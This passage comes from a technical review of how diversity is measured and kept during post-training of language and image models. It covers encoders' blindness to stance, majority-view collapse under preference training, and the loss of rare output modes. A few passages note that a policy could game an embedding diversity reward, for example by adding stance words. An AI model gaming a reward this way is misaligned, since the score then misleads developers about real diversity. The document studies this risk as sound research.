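Llama 3.2 did as well with four solutions using four different approaches (45.6%) as with 16 solutions using a single approach (45.0%). A likely reason is that solutions with the same approach tend to fail in the same way, so their wrong answers can outvote the right one. Varying the approach also helped when a separate model chose the best solution and when only one of the 16 solutions had to be correct.

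These gains partly depend on good plans, which GPT-5.2 wrote in the main experiment. When GPT-4o mini wrote its own, four approaches raised the majority-vote result from 67.4% to 69.8%, a smaller but still statistically significant improvement.

The model must also be able to carry out the alternatives. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-4B on responses that each contained three correct solutions. In one copy's training data, the three solutions used different approaches, and in the other's they used the same approach in different formats. The two copies were about equally accurate when asked for a single solution. When they wrote three, the copy trained on different approaches was 11.7 percentage points more accurate on problems whose alternative approaches Qwen3-4B could already execute. On 30 problems where only a stronger model had managed several approaches, the advantage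 was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −0.4 to 7.5. Thirty problems are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but an approach the model can't complete contributes little to a vote.

A smaller repertoire also doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH500, a 500-problem test set, from 73.0% to 87.1%. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.6%. On BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, the same training raised both figures, the second from 34% to 51%. Developers who can make many attempts at a problem therefore have a reason to preserve rare approaches, while those who use only one answer may gain more from a model that concentrates on its most reliable method.

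## Can values and viewpoints converge unseen?

People disagree about whether abortion should be legal or whether money brings happiness, and no program can check which answer is right. A model that always takes the same side on such a question loses variety, but an accuracy test would not detect the loss. A text's stance is its position for or against a claim. Values are the broader priorities, such as liberty or tradition, that lead people to their stances.

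An embedding diversity score could miss a loss of diversity in values and viewpoints. Texts that take opposite sides on a question share its topic and much of its vocabulary, so an encoder may place them closer together than texts that take the same side but use different examples.

### Opposite sides in the same words

Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) tested this suspicion in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* because they wanted to use embeddings to group participants in online deliberations by opinion. In one example, they compared a statement that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics with two rewrites. The first keeps the wording but changes "legal" to "illegal" and gives religion a place in politics. The second keeps the stance but argues in new words for legislation that "remains secular, without religious influence". With the encoder sentence-T5-XL,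 the original had a similarity of 0.87 to the rewrite that reversed its stance and 0.82 to the one that kept it.

These similarities correspond to cosine distances of 0.13 for reversing the stance and 0.18 for rewording it. Suppose a group of four responses contains two copies of the original and two of its reversal. Two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and four have a distance of 0.13, so the mean distance is 0.087. Four differently worded statements of the original stance, each 0.18 from the others, have a mean distance of 0.18. The group with only one stance would earn about twice the diversity reward of the group with both.

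To find out how common such reversals are, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite real participants' statements in the same two ways, producing 875 sets of three texts. An encoder passed if it placed the original closer to the version with the same stance. They also tested encoders on ordinary statements from 11 deliberation datasets, where an encoder passed if it placed a participant's own text closer to a statement the participant had rated higher than to one rated lower. Guessing would give 50% in both tests.

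| Encoder | Ordinary statements | Rewritten statements | Rewritten statements, after tuning for stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large | 59.2% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

The rewritten statements are a deliberately hard test, since two people who disagree seldom write nearly identical sentences. On ordinary statements, all four encoders did better than chance. When statements were ranked by embedding distance from a participant's own text, participants approved of the closest fifth 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the farthest fifth. Embedding distance therefore reflects opinion to some extent, but how much depends on the topic. Sentence-T5-XL was right 81% of the time in one survey on abortion and 56% of the time in a discussion of Brexit.

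Blair and colleagues conclude that most of this success arises because people who share an opinion often share wording. A policy in training can break that correlation by varying its wording while expressing the same opinion.

### What the vectors retain about stance

Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) observed in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* that sentence encoders group texts by topic and struggle to separate opposing views. Similarly, *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose text encoders fail even a simple comparison involving a sentence and its negation.

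The encoders don't discard the information entirely, however. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text embeddings of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, and in a fairly consistent direction for different concepts. A classifier could use such a direction, but cosine distance hardly registers it. If both vectors have the same length, a move of 31% leaves them with a cosine similarity of

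$$1-\frac{0.31^2}{2}\approx 0.95$$

Blair and colleagues showed that stance can also be recovered from the embeddings. They left sentence-T5-XL unchanged and, for each dataset, used participants' votes to learn a linear map from the embeddings to just 20 numbers. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 77.6% on ordinary statements and reached 81.1% on the rewritten ones, which the maps had not been trained on. In the example about religion, similarity fell to −0.74 for the opposing statement and rose to 0.99 for the agreeing one.

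A developer could compute a diversity score from these 20 numbers instead of the full embedding. About 50 labeled comparisons on a topic were enough for the map to outperform an encoder tuned for opinions in general. But the map needs labels for every topic, and a model in post-training answers questions on thousands of topics for which nobody has collected votes.

Tuning the encoder needs no votes on each topic, but the results are uneven. Blair and colleagues trained encoders on synthetic texts in which stance and wording pointed in opposite directions. After this training, BGE-large and all-mpnet-base-v2 still chose the wrong text more often than the right one, as the table shows. The encoder that Ghafouri and colleagues tuned on arguments for and against controversial claims scored 58.5% on ordinary statements, lower than an untuned sentence-T5-XL.

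Fine-tuning can also create a new blind spot. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested how well encoders retrieve arguments that support or attack a given claim. Of the arguments that Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved, 39.7% concerned the right claim but took the wrong side. Fine-tuning on pairs of opposing arguments reduced this share to 2%. On another set of arguments, however, it raised the share with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%, and from 7.5% to 22.6% for the encoder Instructor-XL. The tuned encoders had learned to rely too much on words such as "supports" and "refutes" and too little on the topic. More varied training data reduced the problem for sufficiently powerful encoders. A diversity score built on an encoder that relies on such words could reward a policy for adding them to its answers.

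### How preference training favours the majority view

A blind spot for stance would matter little if post-training left the range of viewpoints alone. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, explain why it may not. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ and the rest prefer $y'$. A reward model fitted to their choices gives the two answers rewards that differ by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy then satisfies

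$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi^*(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If 80% of raters prefer answer $y$ to the alternative, the odds are 4 to 1. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that produces both answers equally often, the trained policy produces $y$ about a million times as often as the alternative ($4^{10}$ to 1). A group of four or ten samples would almost never contain the minority view, so even a diversity reward with a perfect encoder would have no minority answer to reward.

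To fix this, Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with strength $\alpha$, rewards the policy's entropy, which is how evenly it spreads probability over outputs. The other, with strength $\beta$, keeps outputs likely under the reference model. The raters' odds are now raised to the power $1/\alpha$ instead of $1/\beta$. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the policy reproduces the 4-to-1 split at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.2$, one of the settings in their experiments, it still favors the majority answer by about 1,000 to one. The entropy term uses no encoder, so it can't undervalue a change of stance because the wording is similar.

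Experiments confirm that post-training can narrow viewpoints. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained models on data that favoured one end of a scale, such as a spectrum of cultural values. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback all made the model default to one perspective and made it harder to steer towards another through the prompt. A diversity score that compares only answers to an ordinary prompt would miss this loss of steerability, because it doesn't test whether the model can still adopt a different view on request. These experiments used a single one-sided signal, whereas commercial post-training combines many objectives.

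*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found a trade-off between matching a country's values and preserving the diversity of answers. It used questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as religion, family and politics. Its fine-tuning data came from 20 respondents per country, with varied responses to keep the model from learning a single pattern.

A model's typical stance can change without its range of stances narrowing. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked values during post-training and gives the example of a model whose answer on whether to stop immigration moves from neutral to support. If all of a model's answers moved by the same amount, their spread would stay the same, and no diversity measure should be expected to detect the change.

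There is also evidence that some variety survives alignment. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured how repetitive a model's arguments for each value were by testing how well their text compressed. For most of the models, alignment changed repetitiveness very little, and much less than earlier work had found for the diversity of answers to individual questions. This doesn't show that the range of values stayed the same. A model could keep many arguments for fairness while appealing to it more often and to loyalty less often, and compression also responds to wording.

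### Where embedding distance and judged perspectives part

Slocum and colleagues are among the few to have measured both embedding distance and diversity of perspective on the same outputs. They trained Mistral-7B with ordinary DPO and with their own method, then generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured average embedding distances with two encoders, Sentence-BERT and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They also had GPT-4o mini rate small groups of responses for diversity of content, surface form and perspective, and for how far the responses disagreed logically.

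At moderate settings, the measures mostly agreed. More entropy in training or a higher sampling temperature generally increased both embedding distance and judged diversity. At the same level of quality, the new method gave more diversity than DPO with a higher temperature, whether diversity was measured by OpenAI's embeddings, logical disagreement or judged content.

The measures diverged at the highest temperatures, where responses became strings of unrelated words. Distances from OpenAI's encoder kept rising, while the judge often rated these responses as less diverse in content, form and perspective. The experiment doesn't show viewpoints converging among coherent responses while their embeddings spread apart. It was unlikely to, because temperature and entropy raise most kinds of variety together.

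To measure stance more directly, the researchers had each model write 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass test. GPT-4o mini rated each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the standard deviation of these ratings measured the spread of opinion on a statement. On the median statement, the new method at one of its higher settings and DPO at a temperature of 1.4 had similar spreads, both wider than ordinary DPO's.

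This measure uses no embeddings, but it can still count incoherent text as an opinion. In one published sample at the higher temperature, DPO's response to a statement about class and nationality broke down into fragments and called the statement "partially valid", but the judge scored it as strong agreement. Some of DPO's extra spread may therefore come from text that expresses no clear position.

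### Convergence that embeddings do detect

Large comparisons of human and model answers show that embedding scores can help detect shared viewpoints, despite the evidence on negation. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) gave 23 open-weight models 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages and sampled 50 answers to each prompt from every model. Each prompt also had about three answers, each from a different person. The table gives the average similarity between two answers to the same prompt.

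| Measure | Same model, sampled twice | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.857 | 0.657 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.870 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.866 | 0.666 |
| Shared four-character sequences | 0.275 | 0.133 |

Model answers were more alike than human answers in all 13 languages on every measure. The last measure uses no encoder, so embeddings can't have caused the result. The models' longer answers don't explain it either, because the difference barely changed when the researchers cut every response to 500 characters.

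Comparing one model with several people makes the people look more diverse, since a single person asked 50 times would probably repeat things too. Davey and colleagues chose this comparison because many users consult the same model. They also compared different models with each other, using text-embedding-3-small, and found an average similarity of 0.750, still above the human figure of 0.657. The pattern held in 12 languages and reversed in Basque, where some small models wrote incoherent text that lowered their similarity.

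An embedding score would register convergence on this scale, but it wouldn't show how much of the convergence is in opinions. The prompts were general requests to a chatbot, and answers can resemble each other in topic, structure, vocabulary or stance. No one had trained these models to raise an embedding score, so the results also don't show whether the score would still register the convergence after such training.

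Research on editing adds evidence that language models change what a text argues. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after expert feedback. It compared the students' revisions with those of three language models given the same first drafts and feedback. In the embedding space, the students' revisions were small and pointed in many directions. The models' revisions were larger, pointed in a common direction, and moved the essays into a region that no human essay occupied. The pattern appeared with several encoders, and even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections.

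One such correction reversed part of a student's argument. The student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku kept the conclusion but changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and added that the cars needed efficient implementation.

Essays can all move in the same direction without becoming less varied. If every essay moved by the same vector, the average straight-line distance between them would stay the same. The score falls only if the essays also move closer together, as Abdulhai and colleagues report they did. The shared direction can't be attributed to stance alone, because the edits also removed 40% to 60% of pronouns and made the prose more formal, and the embeddings combine these changes with changes in the argument.

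A second experiment by the same researchers measured stance separately. They asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a language model. A judge model labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. Among those who had the model write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without access. Their essays also formed a tight cluster in a plot of the embeddings, so both the embeddings and the stance labels indicated convergence. However, participants chose how heavily to use the model. People with weaker opinions may have been more willing to delegate the writing, which would explain part of the difference.

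### Rewarding coverage of perspectives

No published experiment appears to have trained a policy on a general-purpose embedding diversity score and then measured the range of its stances or values. The concern that viewpoints could converge under such a target therefore rests on indirect evidence about how encoders treat opposing texts and how preference training affects minority views.

The nearest case is a method by Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Its aim is for a single response to present the range of reasonable views on a question. The training data pair each situation with several perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. For each response, a program calculates the reward as follows:

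1. The policy lists the perspectives it has found, then summarizes them.
2. The program hides frequent words from the prompt, so that a shared topic inflates similarity less.
3. An encoder compares the listed perspectives with the reference perspectives, and the program matches each one with at most one reference.
4. The coverage reward depends on the share of references that have a match.
5. A smaller uniqueness reward depends on the share of listed perspectives that the encoder considers distinct.

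Fu and colleagues found that an ordinary sentence encoder was not accurate enough for this purpose, so they fine-tuned one on examples of matching and non-matching perspectives. They measured coverage with a separate model that judges whether one text implies another. On questions with five reference perspectives, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 when trained with the tuned encoder and 42.0 when trained with the untuned one. When trained with neither the tuned encoder nor one-to-one matching, it scored 30.1, below the 33.2 the original model reached when simply prompted for several perspectives.

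The experiment also shows what happened when the researchers gave more weight to distinctness.

| Weight of coverage to uniqueness | Coverage of reference perspectives | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 53.9 | 91.4% |
| 5 to 1 | 54.6 | 97.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 48.8 | 98.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 43.7 | 99.0% |

A small uniqueness reward helped. Without it, responses kept growing longer during training, because the policy could raise its coverage by adding more text. Larger weights raised uniqueness by about one more point and lowered coverage by up to 11 points, so perspectives became more distinct to the encoder while fewer of the intended viewpoints appeared. This doesn't prove that the policy exploited a blind direction, because the training algorithm standardizes the total reward, and a larger weight on uniqueness necessarily reduces the influence of coverage.

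The improvement was also smaller on questions from outside the training data. On the researchers' test set, average coverage rose from 27.2 with explicit prompting to 46.7 after training, a gain of 72%. On OP-Bench, a separate benchmark with a different judge, the same model improved from 0.326 to 0.359, or 10%. This suggests much of the 72% gain came from learning the kinds of perspectives in the training set.

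Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) avoid text embeddings in *Persona Generators*, which aims to create groups of simulated people with a wide range of opinions. For each topic, a language model writes a questionnaire with two or three named axes, such as attitudes to cost or diet for customers of a food delivery service. Each simulated person answers on a five-point scale, and their average answers along each axis become their coordinates. Familiar formulas, including mean pairwise distance and the distance between the closest pair, can then measure differences in opinion instead of text.

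An evolutionary search used six such measures to improve the code that generates the personas, without changing the language model's weights. On ten topics the search had not used, the resulting groups were more diverse than those from every baseline on all six measures. Giving two personas different descriptions does not raise these scores if their opinions are the same. However, the method can only preserve variety along the axes the questionnaire names, so simulated customers could span every attitude to cost and diet while all holding the same view of the couriers' working conditions.

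## Do rare kinds of output disappear unnoticed?

A model asked for a wedding toast might almost always write a sincere or funny one, and write one in verse only once in a thousand attempts. The failures described so far mostly arise because an encoder places different outputs too close together, but toasts in verse could disappear unnoticed even if the encoder separated them perfectly. Most diversity formulas weight each mode by how often it occurs, and training usually computes the score on groups of outputs too small to include a rare mode.

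### How much a rare mode adds to the score

Suppose a policy has twenty modes whose embeddings are all orthogonal to one another. Ten common modes share 99% of the probability equally, and ten rare modes share the remaining 1%. Each common mode then has a probability of 0.099 and each rare mode 0.001. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, prove that for modes like these, the eigenvalues of the normalized similarity matrix are simply the modes' shares of the sample. In a large sample, the Vendi Score is therefore

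$$\exp\bigl(-10\cdot0.099\log0.099-10\cdot0.001\log0.001\bigr)=10.58$$

If the rare modes vanish and the common ones absorb their probability, the score falls by only about 5%, to 10.00, even though the policy has lost half of its modes. Mean pairwise distance falls even less, from 0.902 to 0.900.

Pasarkar and Dieng extend the Vendi Score to a family of scores that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. The score of order $q$ is

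$$\text{Vendi}_q=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{1-q}\log\sum_{i}\lambda_i^{\,q}\Bigr)$$

where the sum covers the nonzero eigenvalues. The original score is the limit as $q$ approaches 1. Order 0 counts the nonzero eigenvalues, and infinite order is one divided by the largest eigenvalue, so it depends only on the dominant direction.

The table gives these scores for the twenty modes. The last column adds some variation within each mode, assuming that 2% of each embedding's squared length reflects wording and is spread evenly over 100 directions unrelated to the modes.

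| Order $q$ | With rare modes | Without rare modes | Fall | Fall if wording also varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 50% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 17.21 | 10.00 | 42% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 11.99 | 10.00 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 | 10.58 | 10.00 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10.20 | 10.00 | 2% | 2% |
| ∞ | 10.10 | 10.00 | 1% | 1% |

Order 0 looks ideal only when the wording doesn't vary, because it gives every nonzero eigenvalue the same weight. A direction that reflects a trivial change of phrase therefore counts as much as a whole mode. Pasarkar and Dieng call order 0 uninformative. With varied wording, the order 0.5 score responds most strongly to the loss of modes, but it falls by only 12% when half of them disappear.

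Pasarkar and Dieng's own tests show the same trade-off. In small collections of coloured shapes, the original score stayed near 3 when they added a fourth, rare kind, while orders below 1 came closer to 4. They also ran a more realistic test on simulations of the molecule alanine dipeptide, in which about 1% of the molecules have a "left-handed" shape. Removing all of these changed the scores by a few percent at most. The change was clear at orders 0.5 and 1 but barely visible at order 0.1, probably because the molecules also vary widely within each shape.

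The order that best detects a missing mode isn't necessarily the best one to optimize. Pasarkar and Dieng also used the scores to push simulated copies of the molecule apart. The infinite-order score, which had barely detected that the left-handed shape was missing, produced the most transitions into and out of that shape early in the simulation. Simulations using order 0.1 converged more slowly than the others. The molecule had only one important barrier to cross, and Pasarkar and Dieng expect lower orders to be necessary when there are several. The "energy" measure discussed earlier similarly works well as a target even though it is poor at comparing datasets.

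### Most groups contain no rare mode

The calculations above assume a large sample. In training, the program computes the score on a handful of responses, and a mode with probability $p$ appears in a group of $n$ with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A mode with a probability of 1% appears in 7.7% of groups of eight responses and 3.9% of groups of four. A group would need 69 responses to have an even chance of including it. The ten rare modes in the twenty-mode policy have a combined probability of 1%, so about 92% of groups of eight contain none of them. Any particular rare mode appears in 0.8% of groups of eight.

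Using a lower order can't solve this problem. Order 0, which counts distinct modes in this example, averages 5.74 over groups of eight when the policy produces the rare modes and 5.70 when it doesn't. Losing the rare modes therefore lowers the score by less than 1% on the groups used in training, although it halves the score on the full distribution.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied how group size affects rare solutions in RLVR. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, because every reward then equals the group average. Let $\mu$ be the probability of a correct answer and $\tau$ the probability of a particular rare kind of correct answer. The probability that a group of $N$ produces an update but contains no example of the rare kind is

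$$(1-\tau)^N-(\mu-\tau)^N-(1-\mu)^N$$

If half of all answers are correct and 1% are correct in the rare way, the probability that a group produces an update without including the rare solution is 49% for groups of two, 92% for groups of eight, 72% for 32 and 28% for 128. Very small groups often produce no update, and very large groups usually include the rare solution. Medium-sized groups, which are common in practice, produce updates frequently but often miss the rare solution.

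A training update can make the rare solution less likely if the sampled group doesn't contain it. Probabilities must sum to one, so when training raises the probability of the correct answers in the group, other answers lose some, including correct ones outside the group. Plyusov and colleagues show mathematically that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of the unsampled correct ones falls. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems using five group sizes.

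| Group size | Single-attempt accuracy | Solved within 256 attempts | Drop in log-probability of rare solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

The last column follows a fixed set of correct solutions that the base model already considered unlikely. These solutions lost the most probability at group sizes of 8 and 16. At a group size of 8, the trained model also solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model, which solved 70.5%.

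The results within 256 attempts are weaker evidence about rare modes than the last column. Plyusov and colleagues found a similar decline in mazes where only one path counted as correct, so the measure can fall even when there are no alternative solutions to lose. The sweep also covers only one model, and none of these runs used a diversity reward. With such a reward, a group of correct but different answers would usually produce an update. That would remove some of the protection that small groups have when most of them produce no update, but it would also increase the reward for a rare answer whenever one appeared.

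### What happens when a rare mode does appear

A rare response can receive much more diversity credit than a common one. Suppose seven of eight responses are identical and the eighth has an embedding orthogonal to theirs. With the log-determinant score that Chen and colleagues use, the rare response receives a credit of 0.69 and each of the others 0.13. With mean pairwise distance, the credits are 0.25 and −0.04. However, if only correct responses receive diversity credit, a rare approach that the model often gets wrong may gain little on average.

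The bonus also depends on how unusual a response is within its group, which is different from how rare it is under the policy. In the twenty-mode example, a response from a common mode has a 48% chance of being the only one of its kind in a group of eight. When it is, it earns the same diversity credit as a response from a mode a hundredth as likely. The bonus therefore strongly favours rare modes only when one or two answers dominate.

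A simple model shows when the bonus is enough on average. Suppose a policy chooses between a common answer and a rare one at a distance of 1, and the common answer's quality reward is higher by $g$. Each response also earns its average distance from the rest of the group, multiplied by a weight $w$. If the rare answer has probability $b$, its expected bonus is $w(1-b)$ and the common answer's is $wb$. Ignoring the KL penalty and chance, the two break even at

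$$b=\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1-\frac{g}{w}\Bigr)$$

The bonus shrinks as an answer becomes common, so in principle it can reverse the decline of a rare kind of answer. If the quality gap between the two answers is half the bonus's weight, the rare answer settles at 25% of outputs. If the gap is at least as large as the weight, the bonus can't sustain the rare answer. If the two answers are equally good, the rare one rises to 50%, which may be far more often than users want a toast in verse.

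Chance makes it less certain that the bonus will rescue a rare answer. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the noise from finite groups to genetic drift, in which even a useful gene can die out by chance if few animals carry it. Similarly, a good but rare answer can decline over a series of updates that never sample it, and as it becomes less likely, the bonus has fewer chances to act on it. The fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size, so increasing it from 8 to 32 only halves them. A mode with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one of every 125 groups of eight. Training runs usually repeat a prompt far fewer than 125 times, so the bonus can help only if what the model learns from unusual answers transfers between prompts.

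The correctness reward may also push the model towards a single strategy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, define a strategy as a set of solutions whose probabilities tend to rise or fall together when the model is updated. Under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of responses, they prove that GRPO and two related algorithms will, with high probability, concentrate nearly all of the model's probability on one strategy per problem. They also prove that a KL penalty of fixed strength can't prevent this if the best strategy's reward advantage is large enough relative to the penalty. The theorems don't cover training with a diversity reward, but they describe the pressure such a reward would have to overcome.

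Both groups of researchers found ways to reduce the loss without an embedding score. Plyusov and colleagues give less weight to groups in which most answers are correct. With groups of eight answers, this raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%. The average embedding distance between correct solutions to the same problem was also higher than under ordinary GRPO, and a GPT-5.1 judge rated their strategies as more diverse. Huang and colleagues have another language model write short descriptions of different solution methods in advance, and generate a separate group of responses for each. The policy then doesn't have to produce a rare method by chance before training can reinforce it. Neither study trained on an embedding diversity score, so it remains unclear how often a bonus from such a score would preserve a rare mode.

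### How many samples a reliable score needs

After training, a developer can check for missing kinds of output in a larger sample of thousands of outputs. How large the sample must be depends on the similarity function. In *On the Statistical Complexity of Estimating VENDI Scores from Empirical Data*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) computed the Vendi Score of progressively larger samples from ImageNet, using DINOv2, an image encoder that produces 768 numbers per image. With cosine similarity, the score levelled off at about 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity function, which falls off more sharply with distance, the score was still rising considerably at 20,000. They found the same difference with GPT-4's paragraphs about 100 countries and with videos.

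They attribute the difference to the number of dimensions available. With cosine similarity, the score cannot exceed that number, and a sample size proportional to it is enough. A Gaussian function has no such limit. Larger samples soon become impractical because the time needed to compute an exact score grows with the cube of the sample size. Researchers rarely use samples larger than 20,000.

The scores that converge quickly also respond least to rare modes. Ospanov and Farnia prove that for orders of 2 and above, the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Those orders give little weight to small eigenvalues, which are the hardest to estimate and are also the ones that rare modes produce. The truncated score they propose for the original order makes a similar compromise by keeping only the $t$ largest eigenvalues and dividing the sum of the rest equally among those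 $t$. They use $t=10{,}000$, which retains much detail, but with $t=10$ in the twenty-mode example, the truncated score is 10.00, the same as if the policy had no rare modes.

### Generated images compared with real ones

Without a baseline, a high score doesn't show whether rare modes are missing. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) compared images from existing generators with equally large samples of real images. On every dataset tested, the real images had a higher Vendi Score than the images from any generator.

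| Dataset | Real images | Best generator |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | 2,280 |
| FFHQ (faces) | 513 | 344 |
| LSUN (bedrooms) | 275 | 239 |

These results used DINOv2 and a Gaussian similarity function. With three other encoders, real images were always at least as diverse as the generated ones.

The totals don't show which images are missing, but comparing scores of different orders gives a hint. If a generator mainly lost rare kinds of image, its original score should fall by a larger percentage than its order-2 score, as in the twenty-mode example. All eight face generators showed this pattern. The best one reached 67% of the real images' original score and 73% of their order-2 score. But only two of the six ImageNet generators and three of the seven bedroom generators showed it. Less variation in fine detail could also produce this pattern, so missing rare modes are at most part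 of the explanation.

Farnia and colleagues suggest that the shortfall starts with the training data. They prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never decreases as a sample grows, so a finite training set tends to be less diverse than the population it comes from. They also trained the generator StyleGAN-XL on all, half and a tenth of ImageNet, and the Vendi Scores of its images were 2,203, 1,432 and 255 respectively.

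The smaller datasets' own lack of diversity can't explain a drop that large. A tenth of ImageNet is still about 100,000 images. If the researchers chose them at random, a sample of 20,000 should score about the same as 20,000 images from the full dataset. A generator that faithfully reproduced its smaller training set would therefore have kept a high score, so most of the variety must have disappeared during training. Coverage, a popular reference-based measure of the share of real images with a generated image nearby, fell only from 0.96 to 0.93 while the Vendi Score fell by 88%.

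*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Image Retrieval Score (IRS), a more direct measure of which real images a generator can match. For every generated image, the researchers find the training image with the closest embedding, then count how many different training images they retrieved. If a supposedly thousand-sided die shows only ten different numbers in a thousand rolls, it probably doesn't have a thousand sides. Similarly, frequent repeats among the retrieved images suggest that the generator covers only part of the training set. From the number of repeats, the researchers estimate how much of the training set the generator would reach with unlimited samples, then divide this estimate by the equivalent figure for real images that weren't in the training set.

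The best ImageNet generator, EDM-2-XL, reached an IRS of 77%. The smallest model in the same family reached 46%, although their FIDs differed by less than one point. When the researchers removed whole classes from a set of real ImageNet images, IRS fell roughly in line with the number of classes left. A generator of heart ultrasound videos did far worse than the ImageNet models, with an IRS of 14.3% after adjustment. Its 1,159 sampled frames retrieved only 692 of 7,465 training videos, while 1,277 real test frames retrieved 1,159 of them.

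The IRS and the Vendi Score sometimes ranked generators in opposite orders. DiT-XL/2 had the highest Vendi Score, 129, but an IRS of only 21%, while EDM-2-XL had a Vendi Score of 83 and an IRS of 77%. This is probably because DiT-XL/2 produced very typical images of each class. A thousand stereotypes, one for each class, would be far apart but leave out most of the variation within the classes. However, the two scores used different encoders, which may account for some of the disagreement.

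The IRS can also miss rare modes. Its estimate for unlimited samples assumes that the generator produces every image it can produce equally often. A hundred samples from the twenty-mode policy would typically contain each of the ten common modes many times and about one of the rare ones. The method would then estimate about 11 modes, or 55% of the true number. Dombrowski and colleagues interpret 77% as the limit no matter how many images the model generates, but some of the missing 23% could be images that it produces very rarely.

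### When the encoder merges unusual inputs

The twenty-mode example has so far assumed that the encoder separates the rare modes perfectly. If the encoder instead maps each rare mode to the same point as a common one, the Vendi Score is 10.00 at every order, whether or not the rare modes exist. A diversity reward then doesn't favour the rare response, even in the few groups that contain one, because the encoder can't distinguish it from a common response.

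Dombrowski and colleagues found that encoders merge many real images, though less severely. They used one set of real images as queries to retrieve images from another set half its size. If every image were equally easy to retrieve, the queries would retrieve 86% of the second set. With heart ultrasound videos, eight general-purpose encoders retrieved between 57% and 70%. Two encoders trained to recognize whether ultrasound frames came from the same video retrieved 81% and 82%. A network with random weights retrieved 73%, more than any of the general-purpose encoders, which suggests that training made those encoders ignore some of the differences between hearts.

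This supports the idea that a general-purpose encoder can merge inputs that a specialist would separate. It doesn't show that encoders merge unfamiliar inputs more than familiar ones, because Inception-v3, which was trained on ImageNet, retrieved 61% of the ultrasound videos and 60% of the images in a similar test on ImageNet. Some images are also closer to the average than others, so even a very good encoder would retrieve them more often and fall short of 86%.

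## What happened when image generators were trained on fixed-encoder scores?

Developers can train on an embedding score more directly with images than with text, because gradients can pass through the encoder to the pixels. Image generators therefore provide some of the clearest evidence of what happens when a model optimizes a fixed encoder's score.

### What people and encoders notice before any training

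Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, argue that nobody can reliably say which of two image sets is more diverse unless the question specifies an attribute, such as the colour of apples or the species of trees. They tested this with image sets based on ten concept-attribute pairs. Each set varied in the attribute, the concept, or both. An answer counted as correct if it depended only on the attribute.

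When the question didn't name the attribute, raters were right 30% of the time with sets of four images and 27% with sets of eight, which is about chance. Naming the attribute raised accuracy to 82.5% for sets of four and 53.3% for sets of eight. Accuracy for sets of eight rose further, to 77.9%, when raters first counted the different values they could see.

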